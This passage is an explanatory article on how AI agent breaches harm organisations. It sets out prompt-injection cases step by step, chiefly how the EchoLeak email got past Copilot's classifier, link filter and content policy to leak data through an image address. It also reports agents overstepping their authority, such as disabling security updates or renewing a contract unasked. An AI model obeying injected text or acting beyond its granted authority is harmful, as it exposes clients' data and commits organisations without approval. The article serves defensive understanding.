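# Why security breaches involving AI systems can do severe harm to organisations

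## What an AI security breach is and what severity means

An AI security breach is an event in which an organisation loses control of its data, money, records or services through an AI system, whether its own or a supplier's. A chatbot that only answers questions can give a wrong or embarrassing answer. If a company lets the same chatbot read its mail and pay its bills, a failure can empty an account or reveal a client's secrets to a stranger. The severity depends on the AI model, but also on which accounts the company connected and how soon somebody notices the breach.

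Official definitions of a breach include incidents that involve no hacker. The *Privacy Breach* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both outsiders who gain access to data and authorised users who open it for an unauthorised purpose. European Union data protection law, as explained to the Luxembourg public on Guichet.lu's *Personal data breach* page, covers accidental as well as unlawful loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. These broad definitions suit AI systems, which can do harm without an attacker.

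### The parts of an office assistant

A hypothetical firm of forty surveyors buys an AI assistant to help run its office. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The model and the software around it make up an AI system. In its simplest form, the assistant can only summarise documents that staff paste into a window.

The firm then connects the assistant to the shared mailbox, the client files, the calendar and the accounting package. Each connection gives the model one or more tools, which are functions it can call to do things like search the files, send an email or issue a payment. The assistant is now an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions through tools as well as writing replies. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says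 the term has no settled definition. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes a model plus software that equips it to take "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" is important because it means that nobody at the firm scripts which tool the assistant calls next.

The assistant needs credentials to get into the mailbox and the accounts. A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password or an API key (a secret string that one program presents to another). For the mailbox, the firm uses an OAuth token, which lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the password. The office manager clicks "allow" once, and the assistant's software then holds a token that works until it expires or someone revokes it.

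Much of what the assistant reads comes from strangers, such as enquiries, attached PDFs and web pages. This is untrusted content, meaning material that an outsider can write or alter and that an AI system may read. An attacker can use it for prompt injection, which means placing text in the system's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. The Frontier Model Forum gives an example closer to the surveyors' situation, in which an email from an unknown sender carries hidden instructions, and the recipient's email agent collects sensitive messages and forwards them to the attacker. Security specialists call both of these indirect injection, because the attacker only writes something the system will later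 read. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system.

The weakness comes from how language models process text. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model receives both as one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that process marks the office manager's request as an instruction and the stranger's email as only something to read. Developers lower attackers' success rate by training models to prioritise the developers' instructions and by adding filters. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection, an older attack on databases, now is.

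### Three ways to lose the same file

Suppose the surveyors hold a confidential file on a boundary dispute, and it ends up with the other side.

An AI security breach may involve stolen access, as when a thief copies an AI assistant's access token and uses it to download a confidential file. The model isn't involved in the download, so any training it has had on confidentiality can't prevent the theft. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government cyber agencies, warns that attackers can steal agents' keys and tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or guard them badly. An intruder who holds them acts under a trusted identity and bypasses the agent's behavioural guardrails.

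The other side can also manipulate the assistant through its inputs, for example with an email whose hidden text asks for the file. The assistant then sends the file itself, using its own valid credentials. Engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with few privileges gets a program with many to act for them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A tampered tool can also return malicious instructions directly to the model, and an attacker can plant text in the notes an agent keeps between sessions, where it continues to influence later tasks.

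The third possibility is a plain mistake. The manager asks the assistant to send the file to Harris, and it picks the wrong Harris. In a stranger example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they force a restart.

In all three cases the assistant's permissions limit the loss, and the client's file is out of the firm's hands. But attacks tend to come closer to the worst that the permissions allow, because a thief looks for the most valuable thing within reach. An error exposes whatever file happens to be involved, and the wrong Harris may simply delete the message. The cases also need different repairs. Replacing the token shuts out the thief but leaves the assistant just as vulnerable to the next malicious email.

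Officials have not settled whether mistakes an AI system makes without being attacked count as security incidents. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose classing attacks on AI as cybersecurity incidents and putting malfunctions in a separate category with misuse. But NIST had listed the behaviour of uncompromised models among the security risks of agents in a request for information four months earlier. The distinction may help in deciding who responds to an incident, but it has little bearing on how much harm was done.

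Using AI to attack ordinary systems is a different problem. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a convincing message and the surveyors' bookkeeper pays a false invoice, AI helped the attacker, but none of the firm's AI systems failed. NIST's request excludes such misuse, and the Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction. Attackers' use of AI affects severity only when it changes how far or how fast a breach spreads.

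### Severity, likelihood and kinds of harm

NIST's *risk* entry defines risk as typically a function of the adverse impacts if an event occurs and the likelihood that it will occur. Severity is the impact alone. Suppose the surveyors install a filter that catches 99 of every 100 malicious emails. The likelihood of a breach falls sharply, but the one email that gets through can do as much damage as before. If they instead stop the assistant from sending messages outside the firm, as many attacks get through as before, but most do much less damage.

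Because nobody can promise to stop every injection, the second kind of measure matters a great deal. David C defines the impact as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the system's tools. Qi and colleagues observe that an injection that produces misleading text in a chatbot can trigger unauthorised code or irreversible actions in an agent. Severity is not fully separable from likelihood, which makes it harder to quantify, because every tool added to an agent increases what a breach can do and may also give attackers another way in.

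A breach can cause several kinds of harm. It can disclose confidential information, as when someone unauthorised obtains the boundary file. It can corrupt records, such as the measurements in a survey that a builder is about to rely on. The firm can also lose service if the assistant wipes the calendar or floods the file server with requests. These three harms correspond to the confidentiality, integrity and availability that security professionals traditionally try to protect. A breach can also cause direct financial loss, such as money paid to the wrong account, and harm outsiders, such as the client in the dispute, who never chose to use the assistant. A single event can cause several of these harms at once.

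In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) offer a finer division. They study agents that damage the organisation deploying them, which they call the owner. By their definition, an agent's actions cause owner-harm when the owner values the state after them, s′, less than the state before, s₀, and at least one of the actions helped to cause the change. If U is the value the owner places on a state, the first condition is U(s′) < U(s₀). The definition only determines whether harm occurred, and severity would be the size of the drop, U(s₀) − U(s′). They sort owner-harm into eight categories, which the surveyors' assistant can illustrate.

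| Category (Zhang and Jiang) | What it might look like at the surveyors' firm | Main kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | The assistant includes the accounting password in a reply to a stranger | Disclosure, with more to follow |
| Infrastructure exposure | It changes a setting and opens the file store to the internet | Disclosure |
| Privacy exposure | It sends a client's bank details to the wrong person | Disclosure, harm to outsiders |
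| Inner circle leak | It tells a rival which developers the firm is courting | Disclosure |
| Asset destruction | It permanently deletes old site drawings while tidying folders | Corrupted records, lost service |
| Exfiltration via tools | It hides client data in the web address of an image | Disclosure |
| Hijacking | It acts on an attacker's planted note in every later session | Any |
| Unauthorized autonomy | It accepts a contract that nobody approved | Financial loss, harm to outsiders |

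The list is most useful on disclosure, which it divides into parts of very different severity. For example, a leaked client list is one loss, while a leaked credential can lead to many. But the last three categories describe how harm happens more than what the owner loses, and direct financial loss has no category, although Zhang and Jiang's test results count 10 of 27 attack tasks as "financial harm". Their example of an inner circle leak, Samsung employees pasting source code into ChatGPT, falls outside the definition because people leaked the code and no agent acted. The definition also excludes a thief who uses a stolen token without involving the agent. Zhang and Jiang accept that one incident can span several categories, and a single author labelled all the scenarios in their benchmark.

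The same action can be harmless for one owner and damaging for another. Forwarding a document to an outside address is routine if the address belongs to the firm's solicitor. Whether forwarding it counts as harm depends on whose data it is, whom the owner trusts with it and what the owner authorised.

### What an agent can reach and what it can finish

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August for companies that deploy agents, offers three concepts for estimating harm in advance. One is an agent's reachable surface, which consists of the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the outside destinations it can contact. For the surveyors' assistant, that means the mailbox, the client files, the calendar, the accounts and, through email, almost anyone in the world.

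The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with enforced security controls in place. A rule in the accounting package that rejects payments to new suppliers is such a control, because it applies whatever the model produces. An instruction telling the AI assistant not to make those payments hardly qualifies, since instructions injected through an email may override it.

The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about before a person or a separate control has to approve anything further. If the assistant may pay any invoice under £500 without approval, and no daily limit applies, the maximum is far more than £500 because it can pay repeatedly. If a partner must release each payment, and reads it before doing so, the most the assistant can complete in the accounts is a draft. The Frontier Model Forum raises the concern that approval steps people passively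 click through create only an illusion of oversight.

Even careful human approval covers only the action being approved. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. The approval can stop a bad message, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records, and it may have another permitted way to pass them on. OpenAI advises incident responders to judge severity by the effective blast radius and by what the agent completed. A fraudulent payment that the bank refused is still an incident, but not a very severe one. Responders also need to know what has changed, what is still running and whether the same problem could affect the company's other agents.

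OpenAI's main example involves no attacker. A company sets an agent to process invoices. The agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew so that invoice processing can continue. It can reach the payment system, and the vendor and the amount may both be permitted, so every technical check can pass. But renewal means signing a contract that legally binds the company, which the agent was never asked to do and which its access to the payment system did not authorise.

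In OpenAI's comparison, an employee processing invoices recognises a renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone more senior. Fixed software stops when something falls outside the rules its developers wrote. An AI agent may infer that the renewal supports its task and try to pay for it. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to its current task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment, but not for routine invoices.

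The comparison slightly overstates how much safer an employee or fixed software would be. Clerks also renew subscriptions without asking, and fixed software would pay a renewal invoice that met its rules. The agent differs because it can go beyond the invoices it was given and make a payment nobody foresaw, at software speed. In this case the cost is probably one unwanted subscription. But an attacker could exploit the same behaviour with a forged notice that the service expires tonight, and the loss would then depend on which payments the payment system blocks.

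The severity of an AI security breach depends on the access the organisation has granted, the data within reach, how much the organisation has automated, which suppliers it shares with others, and how well it can detect the damage and recover.

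## Access and permissions

An AI agent can act in a company's systems only with a credential that those systems accept. The credential may give the agent a user's permissions, belong to the agent's own account, or happen to be stored on the machine where the agent runs. The kind of credential strongly affects what an attacker gains by taking over the agent.

### How an agent comes to hold authority

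Under delegated rights, the agent acts as the person using it. When a surveyor first asks the agent to search the client files, the file system sends her to a login page. She signs in and agrees to a list of permissions, called scopes, such as "read files". The file system issues an OAuth token tied to her account and those scopes. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the file system checks that both her account and the scopes allow it. An attacker who hijacks her session can do at most what she could, and less if the scopes are narrow.

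A service account belongs to a program, such as an AI assistant. An administrator creates the account, decides its rights and stores its key in the assistant's software. When an employee asks a question, the software presents that key, and the file system checks the assistant's rights instead of the employee's. Because the whole office uses the same assistant, the administrator tends to give the account every right that anyone might need. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes the result for agents that run with high privileges in company clouds. A developer with no access to a code repository can ask the company's agent for the repository's contents, and the agent fetches them using its own rights. An attacker who takes over that developer's account can do the same.

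Rights that one user delegates to an AI assistant can end up working as a shared service account without anyone deciding that they should. The surveyors' office manager clicked "allow" to give the assistant access to the shared mailbox. If the assistant uses her token to answer everyone's questions, even the most junior trainee can search the mailbox with her rights.

Agents can also use credentials that nobody meant to give them. Security engineers use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program picks up from its surroundings. In *Agent Authenticator*, a proposal for a new way for agents to log in, Ganesan (2026) observes that coding agents inherit any keys and tokens on the developer's machine. Most of these are bearer secrets, which anyone who holds them can use from any computer. An attacker who copies one can use it without the agent, even after the session has ended.

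In one of Goel's scenarios, an attacker writes suggested commands into a project's README file, which explains how to use the code. The agent runs them as part of its analysis. The commands collect the credentials stored on the machine, and an outgoing request sends them to the attacker, even though every piece of software is working as intended. In 2025, according to Ganesan, malicious versions of the Nx developer package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using AI tools already installed there to search for secrets.

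An AI agent can sometimes reach more systems than its own credentials cover. Goel describes agents that run in a restricted environment but can start a company's automated build-and-release process, which holds the passwords to live systems. The agent never handles those passwords, but it can write a script and have the release process run it with access to those systems.

### The confused deputy

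The idea that a program's authority can be used for the wrong person is much older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so engineers gave it permission to write to any file there.

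The directory also held Tymshare's billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's licence, which allowed it, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy looked for a check that would have prevented this and found none that worked well. If the compiler refused to write to any file in the directory, it would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file, the other sensitive files would remain unprotected. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody added the licence.

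Hardy attributed the problem to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler used the customer's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but it could not specify to the operating system which one a given request relied on. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer who wanted output in the billing file would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which the customer did not have.

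An agent steered by natural language is harder to fix than the compiler. The compiler's code kept the customer's file name and the statistics file in separate places, so engineers could attach a different authority to each. A language model has no such separation, so nothing in a tool call records whether the manager's request or the stranger's email prompted it. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "instruction boundary collapse" and counts it among six basic design failures in agents. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for the same reason.

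Sometimes an attacker can simply ask an agent to do something harmful, without using hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and can write to files across a company's machines. An insider without IT privileges asks it to apply a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A conventional patching program would have given the insider no way to make the second request.

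Hardy's remedy still works at the level of tools. If the software around the model gives it a reference to only one client's folder, an injected request for another client's file fails whatever the model writes. David C also cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's enquiry would then have only the stranger's access rights, which at most firms are almost none.

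### Two hundred documents or fifty thousand

Suppose a trainee at a surveying firm is allowed to read 200 documents, but the AI assistant's service account can read all 50,000. The trainee asks the assistant to summarise a PDF from a builder that contains hidden instructions to gather client files and send them outside the firm.

If the assistant runs on the trainee's delegated rights, an attacker who hijacks the session can reach 200 documents, or 0.4% of the archive. If it runs on the service account, the attacker can reach all 50,000, even though the attacker's work and the trainee's mistake are the same in both cases.

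An assistant can be designed to show each user only the documents that user may read. This limits a hijacked session to 200 documents if the search software discards the other 49,800 before the model receives any results, and the model has no other route to the files. If the only filter is a line in the model's instructions, the session can still reach all 50,000. Even a good filter in the assistant does not stop a thief who copies the service account's key and uses it to access the file system directly.

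The choice between a service account and delegated rights also changes whom an attacker needs to fool. With a service account, the attacker can target any of the firm's staff, including the least careful. With delegated rights, the attacker has to fool someone with valuable access, such as a partner who can read 40,000 files. Delegated rights therefore protect a firm only as well as it has limited its own staff's access. They also cap the number of documents an attacker can reach, but the trainee's 200 files may still include a valuable one, such as the boundary-dispute file.

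### Permissions that add up

Companies usually connect an AI agent to one system at a time. At one surveying firm, a partner allowed an agent to read client files so it could answer questions about them, and the office manager allowed it to send email so it could confirm appointments. Both decisions were reasonable, but together they let the agent send any client file to anyone, which neither person had approved.

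An agent connected to n systems needs n approvals, but it might move data between n(n − 1)/2 pairs of systems. Four connections make six pairs, and ten make 45. Most pairs are probably harmless, but somebody has to check them to find out. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a paper on the identities that software uses to log in, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn that individually authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody considered when authorising any single step. They argue that existing access-management systems cannot detect when this happens.

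Ganesan summarises a 2025 attack carried out through GitHub, a service where programmers store code. Someone posted a malicious issue, a kind of public comment, on a public project. An AI agent working for a user read the issue, opened that user's private projects and published their contents. The agent's access token covered every project the user could reach. Programmers routinely read private code and post in public, so limiting the agent to the user's own rights did not prevent the attack.

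Permissions also grow over time. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with access to finance, email and contracts, whose owners review its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The tool would have seemed low risk if judged only by its own function. The agencies also warn about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed.

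### Keys in the connectors

Many of these connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking AI applications to outside data and services. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as "search the customer database", and passes the agent's calls to the service behind it. It can run on the user's computer or elsewhere on the internet. A company has to decide who may call the server and what credential the server uses to reach the service.

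On the second point, Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. A personal access token is a string that a user generates so that programs can log in as that user. These static credentials last a long time, and their owners rarely change them. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that OAuth lets a server obtain short-term credentials of limited scope. But many of the services that people want to connect don't support OAuth, so developers use keys instead.

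The figures are rough estimates from Skverer (2025), *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, a study by Astrix, a company that sells credential security. The study used a language model to read the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories, about 30% of which turned out not to contain a real MCP server. Skverer warns that the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials, and it could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Among servers whose type it identified, about 86% relied on static credentials. This is good evidence of what developers ask for in their instructions, but it doesn't show how companies store the keys or how much access each key gives.

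Some of the keys end up in public. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% required a static token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth. The difference between this last figure and Skverer's 8.5% is not evidence of progress, because Skverer counted the credentials that servers present to other services, while Zhou and colleagues counted those that callers present to servers.

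Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. *Exposed by Design* (2026), using a smaller sample, found 687 tools across 640 servers that offered to run operating-system commands without requiring a credential. This is more alarming because a stranger who can run commands on a server can usually do far more than its designers intended.

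OAuth servers can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them end to end and found at least one flaw in each. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample left out 316 servers behind strict corporate controls, so the results may overstate how weak the average company's setup is.

### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow's software, made public in January 2026, shows the danger of combining weak identity checks with a powerful agent. Large organisations use ServiceNow to run help desks and internal services, and its platform can hold employee, customer and financial records. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security for such platforms, found that an outsider who knew only an employee's email address could impersonate that employee to ServiceNow's chatbot, without the usual login or any second factor such as a code on a phone.

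ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own agents. According to AppOmni, these connections shipped with the same secret for every customer and accepted an email address as proof of a user's identity.

AppOmni judged the risk from impersonation alone "relatively minimal", because an attacker could send support staff a message in someone else's name but could not see the reply. The AI agents made the risk serious, because ServiceNow supplied every customer of its AI agent product with an example agent that could create records in any database table, including those that define users and their roles. An attacker posing as an administrator could tell the agent to create a new account with full administrative rights. AppOmni demonstrated this and then logged in, gaining access to nearly everything the organisation kept on the platform.

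Before each change, the agent asked the supposed administrator for confirmation, so the attacker could approve their own requests. An approval step adds no protection when it relies on the same broken identity check as the request.

In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, ServiceNow says an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do. The company rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and classifies it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the technical impact as total and exploitation as none, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in an attack.

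AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025. By 30 October ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts, while customers running their own copies had to install the fix themselves. ServiceNow also replaced the shared secret and withdrew the example agent. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, though it has a commercial interest in that ranking. It also warns that customers can build equally powerful agents of their own, and that forgotten agents can still be dangerous while they remain active.

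The case also complicates the comparison between 200 documents and 50,000. ServiceNow's agent ran with the rights of the user who called it, which is normally safer, but only if the system correctly identifies that user. An outsider who could choose any identity had good reason to choose an administrator's, because the agent would then run with administrator rights.

### Three limits and what they stop

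Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. Of all controls, it most directly reduces the severity of a breach, because an attacker can't use access that the agent doesn't have. If ServiceNow's example agent had been limited to creating help-desk tickets, the same impersonation would have produced false tickets.

Goel tested limits of this kind on an agent built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The agent could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a build process. Goel ran it in four situations, ten times without a limit and ten times with one in each. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for example by reading a secret.

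| Situation (Goel) | Limit added | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can run commands when file access would do | A short list of allowed tools | 4 of 10, then 0 | 7 of 10, then 6 |
| A project file contains injected instructions | A filter on the text | 9 of 10, then 5 | 10 of 10, then 10 |
| Secrets lie in the agent's environment | Removal of the secrets | 10 of 10, then 0 | 10 of 10, then 10 |
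| A build script sends secrets out | A policy check on scripts | 10 of 10, then 0 | 10 of 10, then 10 |

Restricting what the agent could use or run worked better than filtering what it read. The text filter let half the attacks through and added almost 54 minutes of running time. However, the experiment is small, and Goel designed the situations to bring out the risks. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in four, so the limits may not always hold, despite the zeros in the table.

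Giving each agent a separate identity helps contain a breach but doesn't reduce what that agent can access. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that every agent have its own keys and that companies keep a register of their agents. If five agents share one key, a thief who steals it from the least secure agent gets the rights of all five, and the company can't cancel the key without stopping them all. However, a service account that can read 50,000 documents can still read all of them after it is given its own identity and registered.

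A hijacked agent can reach fewer files when each request identifies both the agent and the person it is working for. OAuth has a procedure for issuing tokens that carry both identities, called on-behalf-of tokens. The file system can then allow only what both are permitted to do. If a trainee may read 200 documents and the firm has approved the agent only for current projects, a hijacked session can reach only the trainee's documents on current projects, perhaps 60. Goel notes that this approach requires extra systems for managing tokens and causes some inconvenience whenever the permissions turn out to be too narrow.

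Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them, and the agencies' guidance recommends them for agents, CyberScoop reported. They help less when the thief works quickly. A program that copies 20 documents a second needs about 42 minutes to copy all 50,000, so a token that lasts an hour would not protect any of them. A ten-minute token would limit the theft to 12,000, provided the thief can't renew it. Short lifetimes protect much better against someone who finds a key in an old configuration file months later, because the key will have expired.

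Short-lived tokens give almost no protection against a hijacked agent, which keeps obtaining new ones in the normal way while it follows the attacker's instructions. Kurtz and Krawiecka favour a stricter arrangement, zero standing privilege, in which an agent has no access between tasks and receives it only for the current task. This works well for an agent that pays invoices once a month, but an assistant that reads the mailbox all day would still have access continuously.

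Ganesan also proposes tying each credential to a chip in the machine, so that a copy would not work on any other machine. This would stop thieves from using many stolen credentials at all, whereas short lifetimes only limit how long they can use them. Ganesan has not yet built the full system.

### The cost of narrow access

People often buy AI assistants for their ability to search everywhere. An assistant confined to the trainee's 200 documents will never find the forgotten survey of the plot next door. In Goel's experiment, the limits reduced the number of completed tasks by only one in 40, but the tasks were simple, and Goel leaves open what happens in real deployments where legitimate work needs broader authority.

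The rule that an assistant's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading is particularly restrictive. For example, when a client emails a firm to ask when a survey will be ready, the assistant has to read the email and look up the file to answer. If reading the email removes its access to the files, a person has to look up the answer instead, and the firm loses much of what it paid for.

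A firm can recover some of the value by dividing permissions that are dangerous together between separate agents. For example, one agent might search the whole archive but be unable to send anything out or read outside mail, while another handles the mail without access to the archive. A member of staff would then carry answers between them, which is slower than using a single assistant. Alternatively, a person could approve access one folder at a time, but people who receive dozens of such requests a day soon stop reading them.

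The government agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never to grant them broad access, and to widen their permissions in stages as experience accumulates. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. If followed strictly, the agencies' advice would rule out the surveyors' assistant, because client files are sensitive.

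The objection is strongest for tools that must read widely to be useful. It is much weaker for the excess permissions that the agencies describe, which nobody would miss, such as letting a calendar assistant see everyone's meetings when it needs one person's, or letting an email assistant write to any inbox. ServiceNow's customers probably lost very little when the company withdrew an example agent that could write to all their tables.

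## Data exposure

Many documents in an office stay private only because nobody can find them. Suppose a surveying firm keeps a salary spreadsheet from 2019 in a folder called "misc". Everyone in the firm has permission to open it, but no trainee has ever come across it. Once the firm connects its AI assistant to the file system, a trainee who asks what senior surveyors earn can get the figures in seconds.

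An AI assistant that uses only a trainee's own access rights can still show the trainee a sensitive spreadsheet if someone mistakenly gave all staff permission to open it. The trainee has broken no rule, and a filter that checks each user's permissions would not block the spreadsheet, because the permission itself is wrong. Before the firm had an assistant, the mistake did little harm because finding the file meant opening hundreds of folders. A firm can look for such mistakes before it connects an assistant by listing every file that all staff can open, but the work is dull and easy to put off.

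### How an assistant gathers scattered data

Office assistants commonly use retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, software searches the connected mail, files and chats for relevant passages and copies them into the model's prompt beside the question. The model writes its answer from everything in the prompt. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of an attack on Microsoft's assistant, points out that attackers can exploit this because any passage the search retrieves can influence the answer.

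An AI assistant's answer can be more sensitive than any document behind it. At a surveyors' firm, for example, the assistant might have access to a partner's calendar showing three visits to a larger rival, an email asking the accountant for five years of figures, and a chat message recommending a lawyer who handles mergers. A colleague who saw only one of these would learn little. But if someone asked what the partner was working on, the assistant could combine them and reply that the firm is probably for sale. Administrators can't restrict access to that conclusion in advance, because no file contains it.

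Gathering a firm's data in one AI assistant also saves an attacker time. An intruder in an ordinary mailbox has to guess search terms and read the results. An intruder who controls the assistant can ask in plain English for the firm's most sensitive information.

Intruders can steal sensitive data from an AI assistant's records as well as from the original files. An assistant's chat history can hold extracts from the mailbox, client files and accounts together, and the permissions on the original files do not protect those extracts. In November 2026 an intruder broke into servers at NEAR AI, a company that hosts AI models and agents. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents, and logs also exposed two customers' API keys.

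### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through an AI assistant, an outside attacker needs an assistant with wide access, a way to get instructions in, and a way to get data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has the trifecta if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data.

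An outsider cannot use a hijacked AI agent to steal data if the agent lacks any one of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, or a way to send data out. Without private data, there is nothing worth taking, and without untrusted content, an outsider has no way to instruct the agent. If the agent cannot send data out, it may still show a client's secret on an employee's screen, but the attacker never sees it.

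Ways for data to leave a system are easy to overlook. When an application displays an image from the web, it requests a particular address from a server, and that address can contain any text. If it ends in a client's phone number, whoever runs the server now has the number. Willison considers the ways out almost limitless, because any tool that makes a web request, or even shows the user a link to click, can provide one.

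A firm can roughly estimate its exposure by counting the routes by which private data could leave its AI assistant. The surveyors' assistant reads four private sources (the mail, client files, calendar and accounts), and data could leave it through three channels (outgoing email, calendar invitations to outsiders and web images). Data from any source could leave through any channel, so there are 4 × 3 = 12 routes. If the firm blocks outside invitations and web images, 4 × 1 = 4 routes remain. If it disconnects the accounts instead, 3 × 3 = 9 remain.

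Going from 12 pairs to four makes the assistant easier to monitor, but it may not reduce the worst possible loss at all, because data from all four sources can still leave by email, and an email can carry whole files. Keeping an exit that carries less data at a time would help more. Suppose the firm had kept only image requests instead of email, an image address can carry 2,000 characters, and a typical document has 10,000. Copying all 50,000 documents would then take 250,000 requests, which somebody might notice, though a single request could still carry a password.

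### EchoLeak, from email to disclosure

More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Microsoft 365 Copilot by mid-2024. It had all three parts of the trifecta when researchers at the security company Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw. Copilot could read an employee's mail and files, any stranger could email that employee, and the application that displayed Copilot's answers loaded images automatically. Microsoft had several defences in place, and Reddy and Gujral reconstruct how the attack got past each of them.

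The attack began with an email. Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch messages containing instructions for Copilot. The email got past the classifier because it was worded like a routine request for the human recipient to collect some project files. It also asked the reader not to mention the email in any reply, so that Copilot's answer would not reveal where the request came from.

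The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and the search software retrieved the email as relevant. The email then entered the prompt alongside internal material, and Copilot followed the email's instructions. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the instructions had it write the most sensitive details it had gathered into a web address and include that address in its answer.

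Copilot's output filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites. But Markdown, which Copilot uses to format its answers, allows more than one way of writing a link, and the filter missed one of them. The employee still had to click the link, so the researchers switched to an image. The application requested the image as soon as the answer appeared, and the address it requested contained the secret.

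The last defence was a content security policy, a list of the sites a page may load content from. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser blocked direct requests to it. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web address it received. The page requested the image through this service, which sent a request to the attacker's server, and the secret arrived in the attacker's log. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

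Reddy and Gujral describe the flaw as "zero-click", although the employee had to be using Copilot normally. Copilot worked with the access rights delegated by the employee, so a single email could expose only what that employee could read.

Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Nobody reported any exploitation against customers, and Microsoft said it had no evidence of any. EchoLeak therefore shows what an attacker could have taken, but apparently no customers were harmed.

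EchoLeak was more worrying than most demonstrations of prompt injection because it needed no click and affected an assistant that companies had connected to their internal files. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production system, and say that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. That seems too strong, because Willison lists similar demonstrations against more than a dozen commercial products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Like EchoLeak, these were reported by researchers.

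### Why the pattern persists

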